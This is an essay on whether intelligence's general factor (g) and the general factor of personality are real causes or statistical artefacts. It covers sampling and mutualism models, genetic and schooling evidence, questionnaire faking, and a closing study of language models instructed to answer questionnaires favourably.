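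Dalliard quotes more specific objections from Jensen. If correlations come from shared elements, similar tasks should correlate most. Yet repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate less strongly than vocabulary does with arranging patterned blocks. A supporter of Thomson could answer that the second pair must share more elements than it appears to, but that would fit any result. Brain damage is harder for Thomson's supporters to explain. In the example above, losing all 500 elements behind the first test would also remove half of those behind the second. Some patients, however, lose one ability almost completely and keep others that usually correlate with it. Jensen compared such abilities to two electric motors running off one battery, which both slow down as the battery runs low, although one can break without stopping the other.

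Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson's model produces Spearman's pattern because it assumes that every element can help with every kind of test, and not through the laws of chance alone, as Thomson said. He calls these elements "a gaggle of little gs", general ability cut into pieces and then reassembled. The assumption does matter, because if half the elements helped only with verbal tests and the other half only with spatial tests, verbal tests would not correlate with spatial ones and the tetrad condition would fail.

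The algebra supports Tredoux further than that. The total of all a person's elements, including those that a given test doesn't use, correlates with test i at √pᵢ, which is exactly the test's loading on the supposed general factor. Among people with the same total, the expected correlation between any two tests is zero. The total therefore does everything statistically that Spearman's g does. If all the tests sample one pool at random, every large battery will approximate the same total. This answers Dalliard's objection that under Thomson's model different batteries should yield different general factors, whereas the three in the twin study yielded statistically indistinguishable ones.

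Whether this makes g real depends on what one is claiming about it. Dalliard argues that height is a sum of the lengths of many bones and is still a good way to describe how people differ, so "Sampling does not disprove g". That is right about g as a description or a predictor, but as a cause, the total behaves differently from Spearman's factor. Strengthening one element would raise the total slightly and improve only the tests that used that element, while strengthening a true general ability would improve every test. Thomson wavered on how far to deny that g was real. In his obituary of Spearman, he conceded that there was probably a general factor of intelligence. In 1950 he wrote that the two sides could agree if factors were admitted to be no more real than, for instance, "an index of the cost of living". A year later he removed this passage from the final edition of his book.

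### Abilities that help each other grow

Thomson's elements never affect one another. In the network account of g, abilities do, and van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, worked out what would follow. They borrowed an equation that biologists use for species that benefit from each other's presence:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

The left side is how fast ability i is growing. On the right, xᵢ is its current level, aᵢ sets the pace of growth, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach unaided, which depends on resources such as available brain tissue. Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The paper calls this mutualism.

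Growth stops when each ability equals its own resource plus the help it receives. With two abilities that help each other by an amount m, this means

x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁

and solving the pair gives

x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²) and x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁)/(1 − m²)

Take m = 0.2. A child with resources of 3 and 3 ends up at 3.75 on both abilities. A child with 4 and 3 ends up at 4.79 and 3.96, so a better start in the first ability has also raised the second. If the resources are independent across children and vary equally, the covariance of the final levels is proportional to m + m and their variance to 1 + m². The correlation is therefore

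r = 2m/(1 + m²)

or 0.38 when m = 0.2. The abilities started out unrelated, and neither depends on anything general.

With more abilities, much weaker links are enough to produce a strong first factor. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities and a link of only 0.05 from each ability to every other. The final correlations were close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. By the share formula, correlations of that size give a first component with about 53 percent of the variance. The correlations vanished when the researchers removed the links. When they instead correlated the resources at 0.5, as a g theorist might propose, the results were almost the same as under mutualism. They also reproduced the hierarchy found in real test batteries by making the links stronger within four groups of abilities than between them.

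In this model, two people can have the same high score on the general factor for different reasons. One may have started with exceptional resources for memory and the other for language. A high loading also doesn't establish whether an ability influences the others or they influence it. One ability had the highest loading both in a simulation where it strongly influenced all the others and in one where they strongly influenced it. Training that ability might improve all the others in the first case but do little for them in the second.

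Mutualism explains Jensen's patients better than Thomson's model does. Two abilities may help each other during childhood but work separately in adulthood, so damage to one would then spare the other. The model's weakness is its flexibility. Sixteen abilities have 240 possible one-way links and only 120 correlations to explain, so a version that left every link free could fit almost any correlations. Mutualism's proponents reply that experiments could fix some of the links in advance. They also name results that would count against the model, such as a strong general factor in infancy or a single variable that correlated perfectly with g.

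Another test is to follow people over time. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning puzzles, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model described these changes better than either a g model or a model in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. Their simulations showed that a dataset of this size could have favoured the rival models if they had been true.

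These studies are better evidence for mutualism than any correlations measured on a single day. They cover only two abilities, though, and nobody assigned children to learn more words, so something else, such as good teaching, might have helped the children with large vocabularies improve at reasoning. Even if the links are real, they may account for only part of the positive manifold.

### A shared bottleneck

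Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016 as a version of Thomson's idea that names the elements. In this theory, tests draw on two kinds of mental process. Some are specific to a type of material, such as words or shapes. Others control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing distractions, and are useful for almost any task. Tests correlate because they use overlapping sets of these attention processes, but no single process is necessary for every item. Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain that tests with similar content form clusters because they also overlap in the processes specific to that content.

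The theory differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another only if both are of the same kind. The chance of solving an item is the chance of meeting its attention demands multiplied by the chance of meeting its specific demands, so weak attention limits performance on tests of every kind. On a spatial test, for example, someone with a 50 percent chance of meeting the attention demands and a 90 percent chance of meeting the spatial ones solves an item 45 percent of the time. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50 percent.

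In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), Conway, Kovacs and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 200 independent processes each. Items on reasoning tests used fourteen attention processes on average, and items on verbal and spatial tests used six. A standard hierarchical model with g at the top fitted the nine simulated tests almost perfectly, although the simulation contained no general ability. In the simulation, three measures of attention each helped to predict g, but in three existing sets of data from real people, only one did. The researchers attribute this discrepancy largely to flaws in how earlier studies measured attention. They may be right, but for now the discrepancy counts against their version of the theory. In *What Is IQ?* (2019), Kovacs and Conway conclude from the theory that an IQ score is a formative index of several abilities, not a measurement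 of one.

### What the correlations leave open

Correlations can rule out some explanations. Larger and more varied sets of tests refuted Spearman's original theory, in which g was all that different tests had in common. Some versions of mutualism, such as one in which abilities strengthen each other around a ring, imply correlations that no factor model matches. But a good fit can't show which of the remaining explanations is right. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) fitted a modern form of Thomson's model and found it statistically indistinguishable from the g model, though the two give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

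The inference from a positive manifold to a general ability is therefore invalid, since the same correlations can arise without one, but a general ability may still exist. Thomson, van der Maas and Conway all built their models to reproduce correlations already observed, so reproducing them is no evidence that bonds, mutual help or bottlenecks exist. Van der Maas and his co-authors allow that a full explanation may need elements of several accounts. Shalizi scorns g but leaves open the possibility that it exists, comparing factor analysis to a watch stopped at twelve, which gives no evidence about the time even though it may be noon. He adds that nobody has offered any other kind of evidence for g. Dalliard calls this plainly false and points to research on genetics, schooling, job performance and the brain.

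## What evidence for g goes beyond correlations between tests?

Dalliard defends g with evidence about genes, schools and brains. These all lie outside the tests, so evidence about them could support the claim that g causes the scores, which correlations between tests cannot do. How much it supports that claim depends on exactly what the claim means.

### What a realist has to show

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) distinguish g from a g score, which is only a weighted sum of marks. A good fit to a model doesn't show that the score reflects an underlying ability. They cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and each toss counted as an answer to a test item. Although nobody thinks there is an ability to toss heads, the results fit a standard model of a single ability perfectly.

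But psychologists usually treat the score as more than a sum. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. A psychologist will allow that Jane may really be more intelligent, and can even estimate the probability that the test ranked them wrongly. Borsboom and his co-authors point out that this makes sense only if there is a fact about who is more intelligent, separate from the scores. If g were just the weighted sum, nobody could be mistaken about it, and two different sets of tests would measure two different things by definition. Anyone who uses the factor model in the usual way is therefore committed to realism, the view that g exists independently of the tests and causes the scores, but that view still needs evidence.

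They think a realist can defend the claim that differences in g between people cause differences in their scores, but they reject the further claim that Einstein's g caused Einstein's answers. To illustrate why, they imagine him facing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He holds the numbers in memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not g. In their view, saying that Einstein would have failed if he had been less intelligent only compares him with a less intelligent person. With height, one person can stand in for another, because platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelves as a taller man. Nobody has shown that raising or lowering one person's g is likewise equivalent to replacing that person with another.

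In 2015 the philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable can't be a cause unless it is a cause within each person. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?*, crediting him with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. If Weinberger is right, realists must also show that changing a person's g would change that person's scores. On both views, a factor found by comparing people doesn't by itself describe anything inside an individual.

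The two kinds of structure also differ in practice. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) tracked 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties, who each performed nine tasks on about 100 days over six months. The tasks covered perceptual speed, working memory and memory for things like word lists. The patterns in how a person's scores rose and fell together from day to day varied from person to person and differed greatly from the usual pattern of differences between people. The general factor was much weaker within people than between them.

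The result undermines the common practice of using correlations between people to infer how one person's mind works. It doesn't refute g as a cause of lasting differences between people, because daily changes may reflect sleep or motivation, and a perfectly stable g couldn't make anyone's scores rise and fall together over time.

### The proportionality test

If g causes the scores, anything that works by changing g must leave a particular pattern in them. In the one-factor model, a person's score on test i is λᵢθ + εᵢ, the test's loading times the person's standing on the factor, plus a part peculiar to the test. Suppose that a treatment raises everyone's θ by δ and has no other effect. The score becomes λᵢ(θ + δ) + εᵢ, so

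shift in test i = λᵢδ

and dividing each test's shift by its loading must always give the same number, δ. In Spearman's table, for example, English has a loading of 0.80 on the common factor and pitch has a loading of 0.67. A treatment that raised English by 0.40 standard deviations through the factor would have a δ of 0.50, so it would have to raise pitch by about 0.34. If pitch didn't change, the treatment must have reached English by some other route.

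VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, proved a more general version of the rule, which holds for any variable related to the scores only through the factor. The variable can be a treatment, a later outcome such as death, or something correlated with the factor, so the test doesn't require a randomized experiment. They applied it to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a short questionnaire that psychologists usually treat as measuring one thing, and to later deaths among the people who had answered it. The results were strong evidence against a single "life satisfaction" variable that accounts for all the causal effects.

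Failing the test could mean that the separate items have effects of their own, or that there are several factors. Thomson's model has no single cause, but a treatment that strengthened every element equally would still shift test scores in proportion to the tests' loadings, so passing the test doesn't prove that a single cause exists.

Realists can also accept some failures. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt test a strict model in which nothing can affect a score except through the factor. Few defenders of g believe this, and Spearman gave every test a specific component alongside g. Memorizing a dictionary would raise vocabulary scores and little else, which would refute the strict model but not the existence of g. Realists do need some influences to shift scores in proportion to the tests' loadings, however. If no influence that anyone examined did so, g would no longer explain anything.

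### Brain size and nerve speed

Arthur Jensen argued in 1986 that g could not be an artefact of factor analysis because it was related to biological variables, though he admitted that its causal nature had not been established. Defenders of g commonly cite its correlations with brain size, the brain's electrical responses to stimuli, the speed of nerve signals, and the brain's rate of glucose use.

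These correlations show that test scores are related to the body, which critics of g can accept. They don't show that a single property produces the scores. If memory, reasoning and spatial skill were separate abilities that each benefited a little from a larger brain, the total score across them would also correlate with brain size.

Jensen had a better argument. He checked whether tests with higher g loadings were also more closely related to a biological measure. This resembles the proportionality test but is easier to pass. Suppose that three tests have loadings of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and that some biological difference shifts them by 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24. The shifts correlate perfectly with the loadings, so they would fully pass Jensen's check. But dividing each shift by its loading gives 0.50, 0.37 and 0.30, and a single pathway through g would make these ratios equal.

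### Genes that affect every test

Genetic studies can apply something close to the full proportionality test. de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, used seven tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The number of people who took each test ranged from 11,263 to 331,679. For every pair of tests, the researchers estimated a genetic correlation, which is high when the DNA variants associated with better scores on one test tend to be associated with better scores on the other. All the correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.53. A single genetic factor accounted for 58 percent of the genetic variance in the tests. Its share ranged from 95 percent for a test of switching between numbers and letters to 9 percent for reaction time.

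The 58 percent is less informative than it looks, because positive genetic correlations guarantee a leading component just as positive correlations between scores do. For seven tests with an average genetic correlation of 0.53, the formula for the first component's share gives 60 percent, close to the actual 62 percent. The genetic data therefore show the same positive manifold as the test scores. They do rule out upbringing as the only reason the tests correlate, but the shared genetic variants could still act on many separate processes.

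The same study also found 30 individual places in the genome associated with the genetic factor. For each place, the researchers calculated a statistic called Q, which is large when a variant's effects on the seven tests depart from the pattern expected if it acted through the factor. Q was significant at 24 places. Three of these were among the 30, and the researchers regard those three as probable false discoveries about g.

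One of the places that failed was in APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The variant's associations with six of the tests closely followed their loadings, and with only those tests it would have looked like a cause of g. But it had almost no association with the seventh, a test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Scores on that test hardly differ with age in UK Biobank, so the researchers infer that the gene affects mental ageing and not general ability.

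Across both groups, 27 of the 51 places are consistent with a path through g and 24 are not. This is the most direct evidence that some influences act on the tests in roughly the right proportions. But individual variants usually have tiny effects on test scores, and a variant can also have a nonsignificant Q because its effects are too small to detect a departure from those proportions. De la Fuente and colleagues say that their discoveries are "insufficient for determining the causes of the positive manifold". They note that genes might instead influence particular abilities, which then influence one another.

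The single factor also depended on the choice of tests. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture* (2024) later analyzed twelve cognitive measures from UK Biobank. Its one-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.71 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A model with three correlated factors scored 0.96. Because those factors correlate, one could still put a general factor above them, but that would repeat the algebraic step that produced g from test scores. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (2025) extracts one factor from twelve tests to remove as much shared variance as possible, and doesn't present it as the best model of ability. Geneticists also know little about what the shared variants do. *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling* (2022) describes the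 biological mechanisms common to different mental abilities as still "relatively elusive".

*Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Fuerst, 2025) compared the two interpretations of g directly, using three American datasets and one British one. It measured genetic influence with polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many DNA variants. In its reflective model, genes affect g, and g affects the tests. In its formative model, genes affect the separate tests, and the tests make up g. The paper reports that earlier studies of this kind had mostly favoured a reflective g. In all four datasets, however, a third model with both routes fitted best, and in that model g carried between 31 and 81 percent of the genetic effect on the tests.

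If those estimates are right, g can't be fully explained as either a pure common cause or a pure index. But the estimates range widely, and a polygenic score is a crude measure for this purpose. Some of its variants may affect memory and others reasoning, and many narrow effects added together can look like one broad effect.

### What schooling improves

Education provides a different kind of evidence, because it affects people after birth and governments sometimes change how much of it people get. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. An analysis of more than 100,000 men found that each extra year added about 3.7 IQ points. The increase could reflect a rise in g or separate improvements in several skills that IQ tests cover.

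Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to separate these possibilities. They studied 1,091 Scots born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at school at about age 11. At about 70, the participants took ten varied tests and reported their years of full-time education. The researchers fitted three models, each controlling for the childhood score. In the first, education affected scores on the ten tests only through g. In the second, it affected g and also two of the tests directly. In the third, it had no effect on g and affected seven tests directly.

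The third model fitted best. Its AIC, a score that penalizes extra complexity and is better when lower, was 19 points below the first model's and 10 below the second's. The third model also fitted best when the researchers restored the three paths they had dropped and when they adjusted each test separately for childhood intelligence.

Ritchie and colleagues published enough correlations for a rough proportionality test. The table below shows how much each test score rises with schooling among people with the same childhood score, and how much we would expect it to rise if schooling acted only through g. The expected rises are proportional to the tests' g loadings and have the same total as the actual rises. Each rise is in standard deviations of the test score per additional standard deviation of schooling (1.13 years).

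| Test at about age 70 | Loading on one factor | Actual rise | Expected rise through g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a story | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Learning pairs of words | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Matching digits to symbols | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Arranging patterned blocks | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Completing visual patterns | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Repeat of the childhood intelligence test | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
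| Searching for symbols | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Reordering letters and numbers | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Repeating digits backwards | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Repeating sequences of locations | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Each actual rise has a standard error of about 0.03, so most of the individual gaps could be chance, though the overall pattern is clearer. Recalling a story and repeating sequences of locations have almost the same loading, but story recall rises about five times as much with schooling. The three tests at the bottom all involve holding items in mind and reporting them in order, and they are the same three that needed no path from education in the best model.

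This is good evidence that some of the lasting benefits of schooling don't pass through g, but weaker evidence that none of them do. Nobody assigned these people to stay at school longer, and a single childhood test can't fully capture how able they were at 11. A general benefit could also have faded over almost sixty years of work and ageing while particular skills survived. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that letting education explain some of what the tests have in common changes the g that is left, so the general factor in the third model isn't quite the same variable as in the first.

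Even a perfect result of this kind would leave the main dispute open. In 1927 Spearman concluded that education mostly influences specific abilities and normally has little effect on g, so a realist can treat the Scottish result as a successful prediction. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) explains why opponents of a causal g can do the same. If g merely emerges from narrower abilities that influence one another, education can act only on those abilities, and a model with a direct path from education to g should fit the data poorly. An intervention that raised many different abilities in proportion to their g loadings would distinguish the two views. Schooling is the most powerful candidate studied at scale, and in this sample it did not have that effect.

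### Can brain theories escape the circle?

Borsboom and his co-authors concede that even the causal claim they defend has a circularity problem, because psychologists can usually identify g only through the test scores it is supposed to explain. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, argues that this problem shaped the whole field. Alfred Binet, who created the first intelligence test, expected its results to agree with teachers' assessments of their pupils. Akbay quotes a critic who calls test construction "a reformatting exercise" that turns one ranking of children into another. Psychologists then, according to Akbay, used the tests to define intelligence and correlations among test scores to explain it.

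Akbay accepts that some circularity is unavoidable when a science begins. Early thermometers, for example, responded to air pressure as well as temperature, and physicists had no perfect thermometer to check them against. Physicists escaped this circularity because better instruments led to a better understanding of heat, which led to better instruments. Akbay thinks intelligence research improved its instruments without gaining a comparable understanding of what they measured.

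Brain research might provide the missing independent check. Akbay considers Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory, which attributes differences in intelligence to a network of regions towards the front and back of the brain. He concludes that it can avoid circularity only to the extent that it goes beyond the concepts of psychometrics. If researchers identify the network by finding the regions that correlate with IQ, the theory will reflect whatever IQ tests happen to measure, including any mixture of separate abilities. It would offer independent support if it could predict something that researchers hadn't used the scores to select, such as which abilities a patient will keep after an injury to one part of the network. Akbay regards the theory as promising because it draws on a wide range of observations about the brain, though it is still based on the older tests.

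Genetic studies face the same difficulty. De la Fuente and colleagues had to define their genetic factor using seven tests, so a genetic variant can be general only relative to those tests. The APOE result shows how much can depend on including one more test.

### Prediction without a single cause

Defenders of g often point to how much it predicts. Akbay traces this defence from the 1920s to Jensen's work in the 1990s and argues that practical usefulness served as an excuse for the lack of a theory. Borsboom and colleagues accept that a mere summary, such as socioeconomic status or a price index, can be useful for prediction. But they add that someone who cares only about prediction has no explanation of why the predictions succeed.

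Some critics accept that g is real. Anderson (2000), in *An unassailable defense of g but a siren-song for theories of intelligence*, calls Jensen's case for it compelling and "a major scientific achievement". But he objects to Jensen's next step, abandoning the word "intelligence" and studying the g factor itself, and he doubts that studying a factor is the way to build a theory of intelligence.

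## Is the general factor of personality a trait or a favourable self-description?

Positive correlations among personality traits produce a first factor, just as positive correlations among tests do, so most of the arguments about g apply to personality too. But ability tests have right answers, whereas personality questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves. Someone who agrees strongly with "I am always prepared" may be well organised or may want to seem so. The general factor of personality (GFP) may therefore measure how favourably people describe themselves, an explanation that doesn't apply to g. The same explanation might apply to the Assistant, a character that developers train to make a good impression.

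### The case for a trait

Musek proposed the GFP as the top of a pyramid of traits, and J. Philippe Rushton and Paul Irwing compared its position to that of g among abilities. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, defend the GFP as a real trait, which they call social effectiveness or emotional intelligence. They don't think it makes narrower traits redundant, since someone can be both friendly and lazy.

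In their explanation, two people are equally prone to anxiety, but one is better at understanding and managing emotions. Anxiety disrupts that person's life less, which lowers their neuroticism score. The same skill restrains anger, impulsiveness and rigidity. Because it pushes all five traits in the socially desirable direction, people with more of it will score better on each.

They also argue that an artefact would be unlikely to affect people's lives. The GFP correlates with supervisors' ratings of job performance, with objective measures of delinquency, and with who emerges as a leader. In one meta-analysis, the correlation between extraversion and job performance fell from 0.15 to −0.01 after the researchers removed the GFP. *A General Factor of Personality (GFP) in the Personality Disorders* (Rushton, Irwing and Booth, 2010) reports that the factor had emerged by the age of two or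 three in South Korean twins, who were too young to describe themselves favourably on a questionnaire.

This evidence shows that the traits share more than noise, but it doesn't rule out self-presentation. An applicant who can work out what an employer hopes to read may use the same insight to please a supervisor. A parent who thinks highly of a toddler may rate the child favourably on everything.

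The link with emotional intelligence is also weaker than it first appears. In a meta-analysis of 142 data sources covering 36,268 people, van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017) found that the GFP correlated at 0.85 with trait emotional intelligence, which people report about themselves, but at only 0.28 with ability tests, in which people solve problems. We would expect this gap if people who flatter themselves on one questionnaire also do so on another. But self-flattery doesn't obviously help anyone solve test problems, so it may not explain the 0.28 correlation.

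### How strong is the factor?

If five traits all correlate at 0.2, the first component explains (1 + 4 × 0.2)/5, or 36 percent, of the variance. It would explain 20 percent even if the traits were unrelated. A common factor fitted to the 0.2 correlations would also explain only 20 percent, because each squared loading would equal 0.2. So a GFP that explains 20 percent of the variance may reflect modest correlations if it is a common factor, but none if it is a component. Van der Linden and his co-authors say the GFP usually explains 20 to 60 percent.

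Revelle and Wilt (2009), in *Is there a general factor of personality?*, answer their own question with "Probably not". They reject the size of the first factor as a measure of generality and use an index called omega-hierarchical. An analyst first lets groups of similar scales have factors of their own, and then calculates how much of the variance in the total score comes from the factor common to all of them:

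ωₕ = (Σ gᵢ)² / Var(Σ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the score on scale i and gᵢ is its loading on the general factor. For five traits that all correlate at 0.2, each loading is √0.2, or 0.447. The numerator is (5 × 0.447)² = 5 and the denominator is 5 + 20 × 0.2 = 9, so the index is 5/9, or 0.56. If the traits correlated only within separate groups, group factors would account for the correlations and the index would be near zero.

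Revelle and Wilt found values from 0.67 to 0.79 for four sets of ability tests, but only 0.29 to 0.35 for four sets of personality scales. On this measure, the GFP is less than half as strong as g.

Musek replied in *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017), a chapter that applies the same index to the Big Five in 21 datasets. The index ranges from 0.33 to 0.76 (median 0.57) with three group factors, and from 0.07 to 0.67 (median 0.40) with two. In one sample of 2,448 people, changing only the number of group factors from three to two lowers the index from 0.40 to 0.07.

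Neither choice works well with only five traits. Sorting them into three groups leaves at least one group with a single trait, which is too few to make a real group. With two groups, there is only one correlation between the group factors, so analysts need an extra assumption to split it into two loadings. The index is therefore a poor guide to the exact strength of the GFP, though both of Musek's medians are below the lowest value Revelle and Wilt found for ability.

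Models with a GFP at the top may also not describe the data correctly. Musek's simplest model has one general factor above the five traits. Researchers usually want a score of at least 0.95 on one fit index, but this model scores lower in at least fifteen of the 21 datasets, including 0.75 in the largest, which has 156,614 people. Musek's modified version, with two more adjustable parameters, fits much better, but some improvement was to be expected because there are only ten correlations to explain.

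Rushton and Irwing reported a GFP in the eleven-scale Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire. *Revaluating the evidence for the General Factor of Personality* (Donnellan, Hopwood and Wright, 2012) tested whether their model would replicate in another 733 people, and presented the results as "concerns" about the original study. Revelle and Wilt call the solutions behind claims of a GFP "implausible (impossible)". A factor model can fit well and still be impossible, for instance if it gives a trait negative leftover variance.

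A weak or badly modelled factor could still be a real trait. These criticisms mainly undermine the comparison with g.

### Making a general factor by reversing the scores

Revelle and Wilt also showed how easily a general factor can appear where none exists. They took 24 variables arranged in a circle, which psychologists call a circumplex and which needs only two independent dimensions. Suppose north on a compass stands for calm and east for sociable, and each questionnaire item points in one of 24 evenly spaced directions. Neighbouring items correlate positively and opposite items correlate negatively. The total score measures almost nothing because the items cancel, and omega-hierarchical was only 0.03.

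Revelle and Wilt then reverse-scored twelve of the items, as psychologists do when they count disagreement with "I am often nervous" as a point for calmness. If the twelve are the southern half of the compass, reversing them makes them point north. Most pairs among the 24 items then correlate positively, and the total score mainly measures north. The index rose to 0.85 with the same answers.

A rough calculation shows where the 0.85 comes from. Suppose that each item has a loading of 0.6 in its own direction, so that 0.36 of its variance comes from the two dimensions and 0.64 is specific to the item. After the reversal, the items' average northward component is 0.64 of what it would be if they all pointed due north. The shared variance in the total score is then about (24 × 0.64 × 0.6)², or 85, and the item-specific variance is 24 × 0.64, or 15, so the shared part is 85 percent of the total.

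Reversing items doesn't change the size of the first principal component, because only the signs of the reversed items' weights change. In this example, the first two components each capture about 21 percent of the variance both before and after the reversal. The demonstration is therefore a reason for caution about positive correlations and high omega values, not about components as such.

Right answers determine the direction of scoring on ability tests, but researchers usually score personality traits toward the admired end, which is why they turn neuroticism into emotional stability. The GFP isn't just a product of this scoring, because many patterns of correlation would include negative ones whichever way the traits were scored. If A correlates positively with B and B with C, but A negatively with C, at least one negative correlation will remain whichever traits are reversed. The Big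 Five tend to correlate positively when each trait is scored toward its desirable end. This is a real finding, but it still leaves the question of whether desirability explains the correlations.

### Flattery, blended items and other people's ratings

Suppose that five traits are completely independent and each has a variance of 1. When people fill in a questionnaire, each of them adds a personal amount of flattery, s, to every trait:

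reported score on trait i = tᵢ + s

If s has a standard deviation of 0.5, its variance is 0.25. Any two reported scores then have a covariance of 0.25 and a variance of 1.25 each, so they correlate at 0.2. This modest amount of flattery is enough to produce the 36 percent component in the earlier example. The scores correlate because people flatter themselves to different degrees. If everyone added the same amount, the averages would rise but the correlations would stay at zero.

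The theory of social effectiveness leads to the same equation, with s as a skill that actually improves all five traits. One questionnaire can't distinguish the two theories, but ratings by other people might. Friends should also notice a skill, but flattery in a self-description shouldn't affect their ratings. According to Replication Index's *The Evaluative Factor in Self-Ratings of Personality Disorder* (2022), a general evaluative factor appears in both self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings, but people and their acquaintances don't agree about who is high on it. People who score high on the factor in self-ratings also tend to overrate their own attractiveness and intelligence. Their scores predict how they rate their own well-being, but not how others rate it.

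Van der Linden and colleagues object that such studies first control for agreement on the separate traits. They argue that this also removes agreement on the GFP, because the GFP is expressed through those traits. They prefer to compare the two GFP scores directly, and studies that do so find substantial agreement.

They may be right about the controls, but a direct comparison of self-ratings with friends' ratings would find agreement even if there were no GFP. Suppose again that the five traits are independent, and that self-ratings of each trait correlate with a friend's ratings at 0.5. The sum of the five self-ratings will then also correlate with the sum of the friend's five ratings at 0.5. A better test is whether self-rated conscientiousness correlates with a friend's rating of emotional stability. A shared trait would produce such correlations between different traits rated by different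 people, while separate biases in each rater would not.

Michael Ashton and his colleagues argue that even those correlations could have another source, because the Big Five correlate when some of the narrower characteristics beneath them do. An item such as "I keep my temper when people let me down" draws on both agreeableness and emotional stability. Scales built from such items will correlate even without a general trait, just as two tests correlate when both require the same two abilities. A friend who answers the same items will blend the traits in the same way, so this explanation, unlike self-flattery, is compatible with agreement between raters. Van der Linden and his co-authors object that removing the correlations among narrow characteristics leaves them unexplained. That is a fair criticism of the statistical procedure, but blending offers an explanation for those correlations.

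### Can researchers remove the flattery, or add more?

Rewording items more neutrally shrinks the GFP but doesn't eliminate it, so both defenders and critics of the trait cite this result. Another approach is to measure the tendency to give flattering answers and control for it, as Rushton and Stephen Erdle did in *No Evidence that Social Desirability Response Set Explains the General Factor* (2010). They reanalysed 29 self-ratings from 322 pairs of twins, using the Lie scale of a personality questionnaire. Such scales ask about virtues that hardly anyone has, so a high score suggests that a person is trying to look good. Lie scores correlated with the traits, but the general factor remained after the researchers controlled for them. They found a similar result for four measures of mood and self-esteem in 133 students.

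This is evidence against the simplest version of the flattery explanation, but its strength depends on how well the Lie scale measures flattery. In the example above, flattery is the only reason the traits correlate at 0.2. If a lie scale correlates with that flattery at 0.5, controlling for it lowers the correlation between traits only to 0.16, and the first component still captures 33 percent of the variance, down from 36. A general factor can therefore remain after controlling for the scale even if it consists entirely of flattery. The scale may also count honest answers as flattery, since some people who claim unusual virtue are telling the truth.

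Carolyn MacCann, Nicola Pearce and Yixin Jiang reported in 2017 that when researchers tell people to fake their answers, the GFP becomes stronger and correlates more strongly with cognitive ability. The stronger correlation makes sense if faking well requires working out which answers will impress.

Schermer, Goffin and Krammer (2019), in *The General Factor of Personality and faking*, studied students who had completed a personality questionnaire when they applied for teacher training. After they were admitted, groups of them took it again with instructions to answer honestly, to fake good, or to reproduce their original answers. The general factor accounted for more than half of the variance in the fake-good condition. It was also strong in the original applications, where the students had a reason to impress but had not been told to.

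These experiments show that self-presentation can produce a strong first factor, and the original applications suggest that it also does so outside the laboratory. Neither shows that self-presentation accounts for the whole factor when people have nothing to gain. The GFP in an ordinary questionnaire is probably a mixture of self-presentation, blended items and perhaps a real social skill, in proportions these studies don't establish.

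### When language models fill in the questionnaires

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) repeated the faking experiment with language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They wrote descriptions of 50 imaginary people with known Big Five scores and asked nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer as each person, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, every model shifted all five traits in the desirable direction, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

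The researchers then paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits and asked the models which one described the person better. A model can't endorse every desirable statement in this format, and only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired version collected half as many answers, which may have hidden some smaller shifts. But most of its scores correlated with the intended personalities at 0.5 or more, so it was still measuring them.

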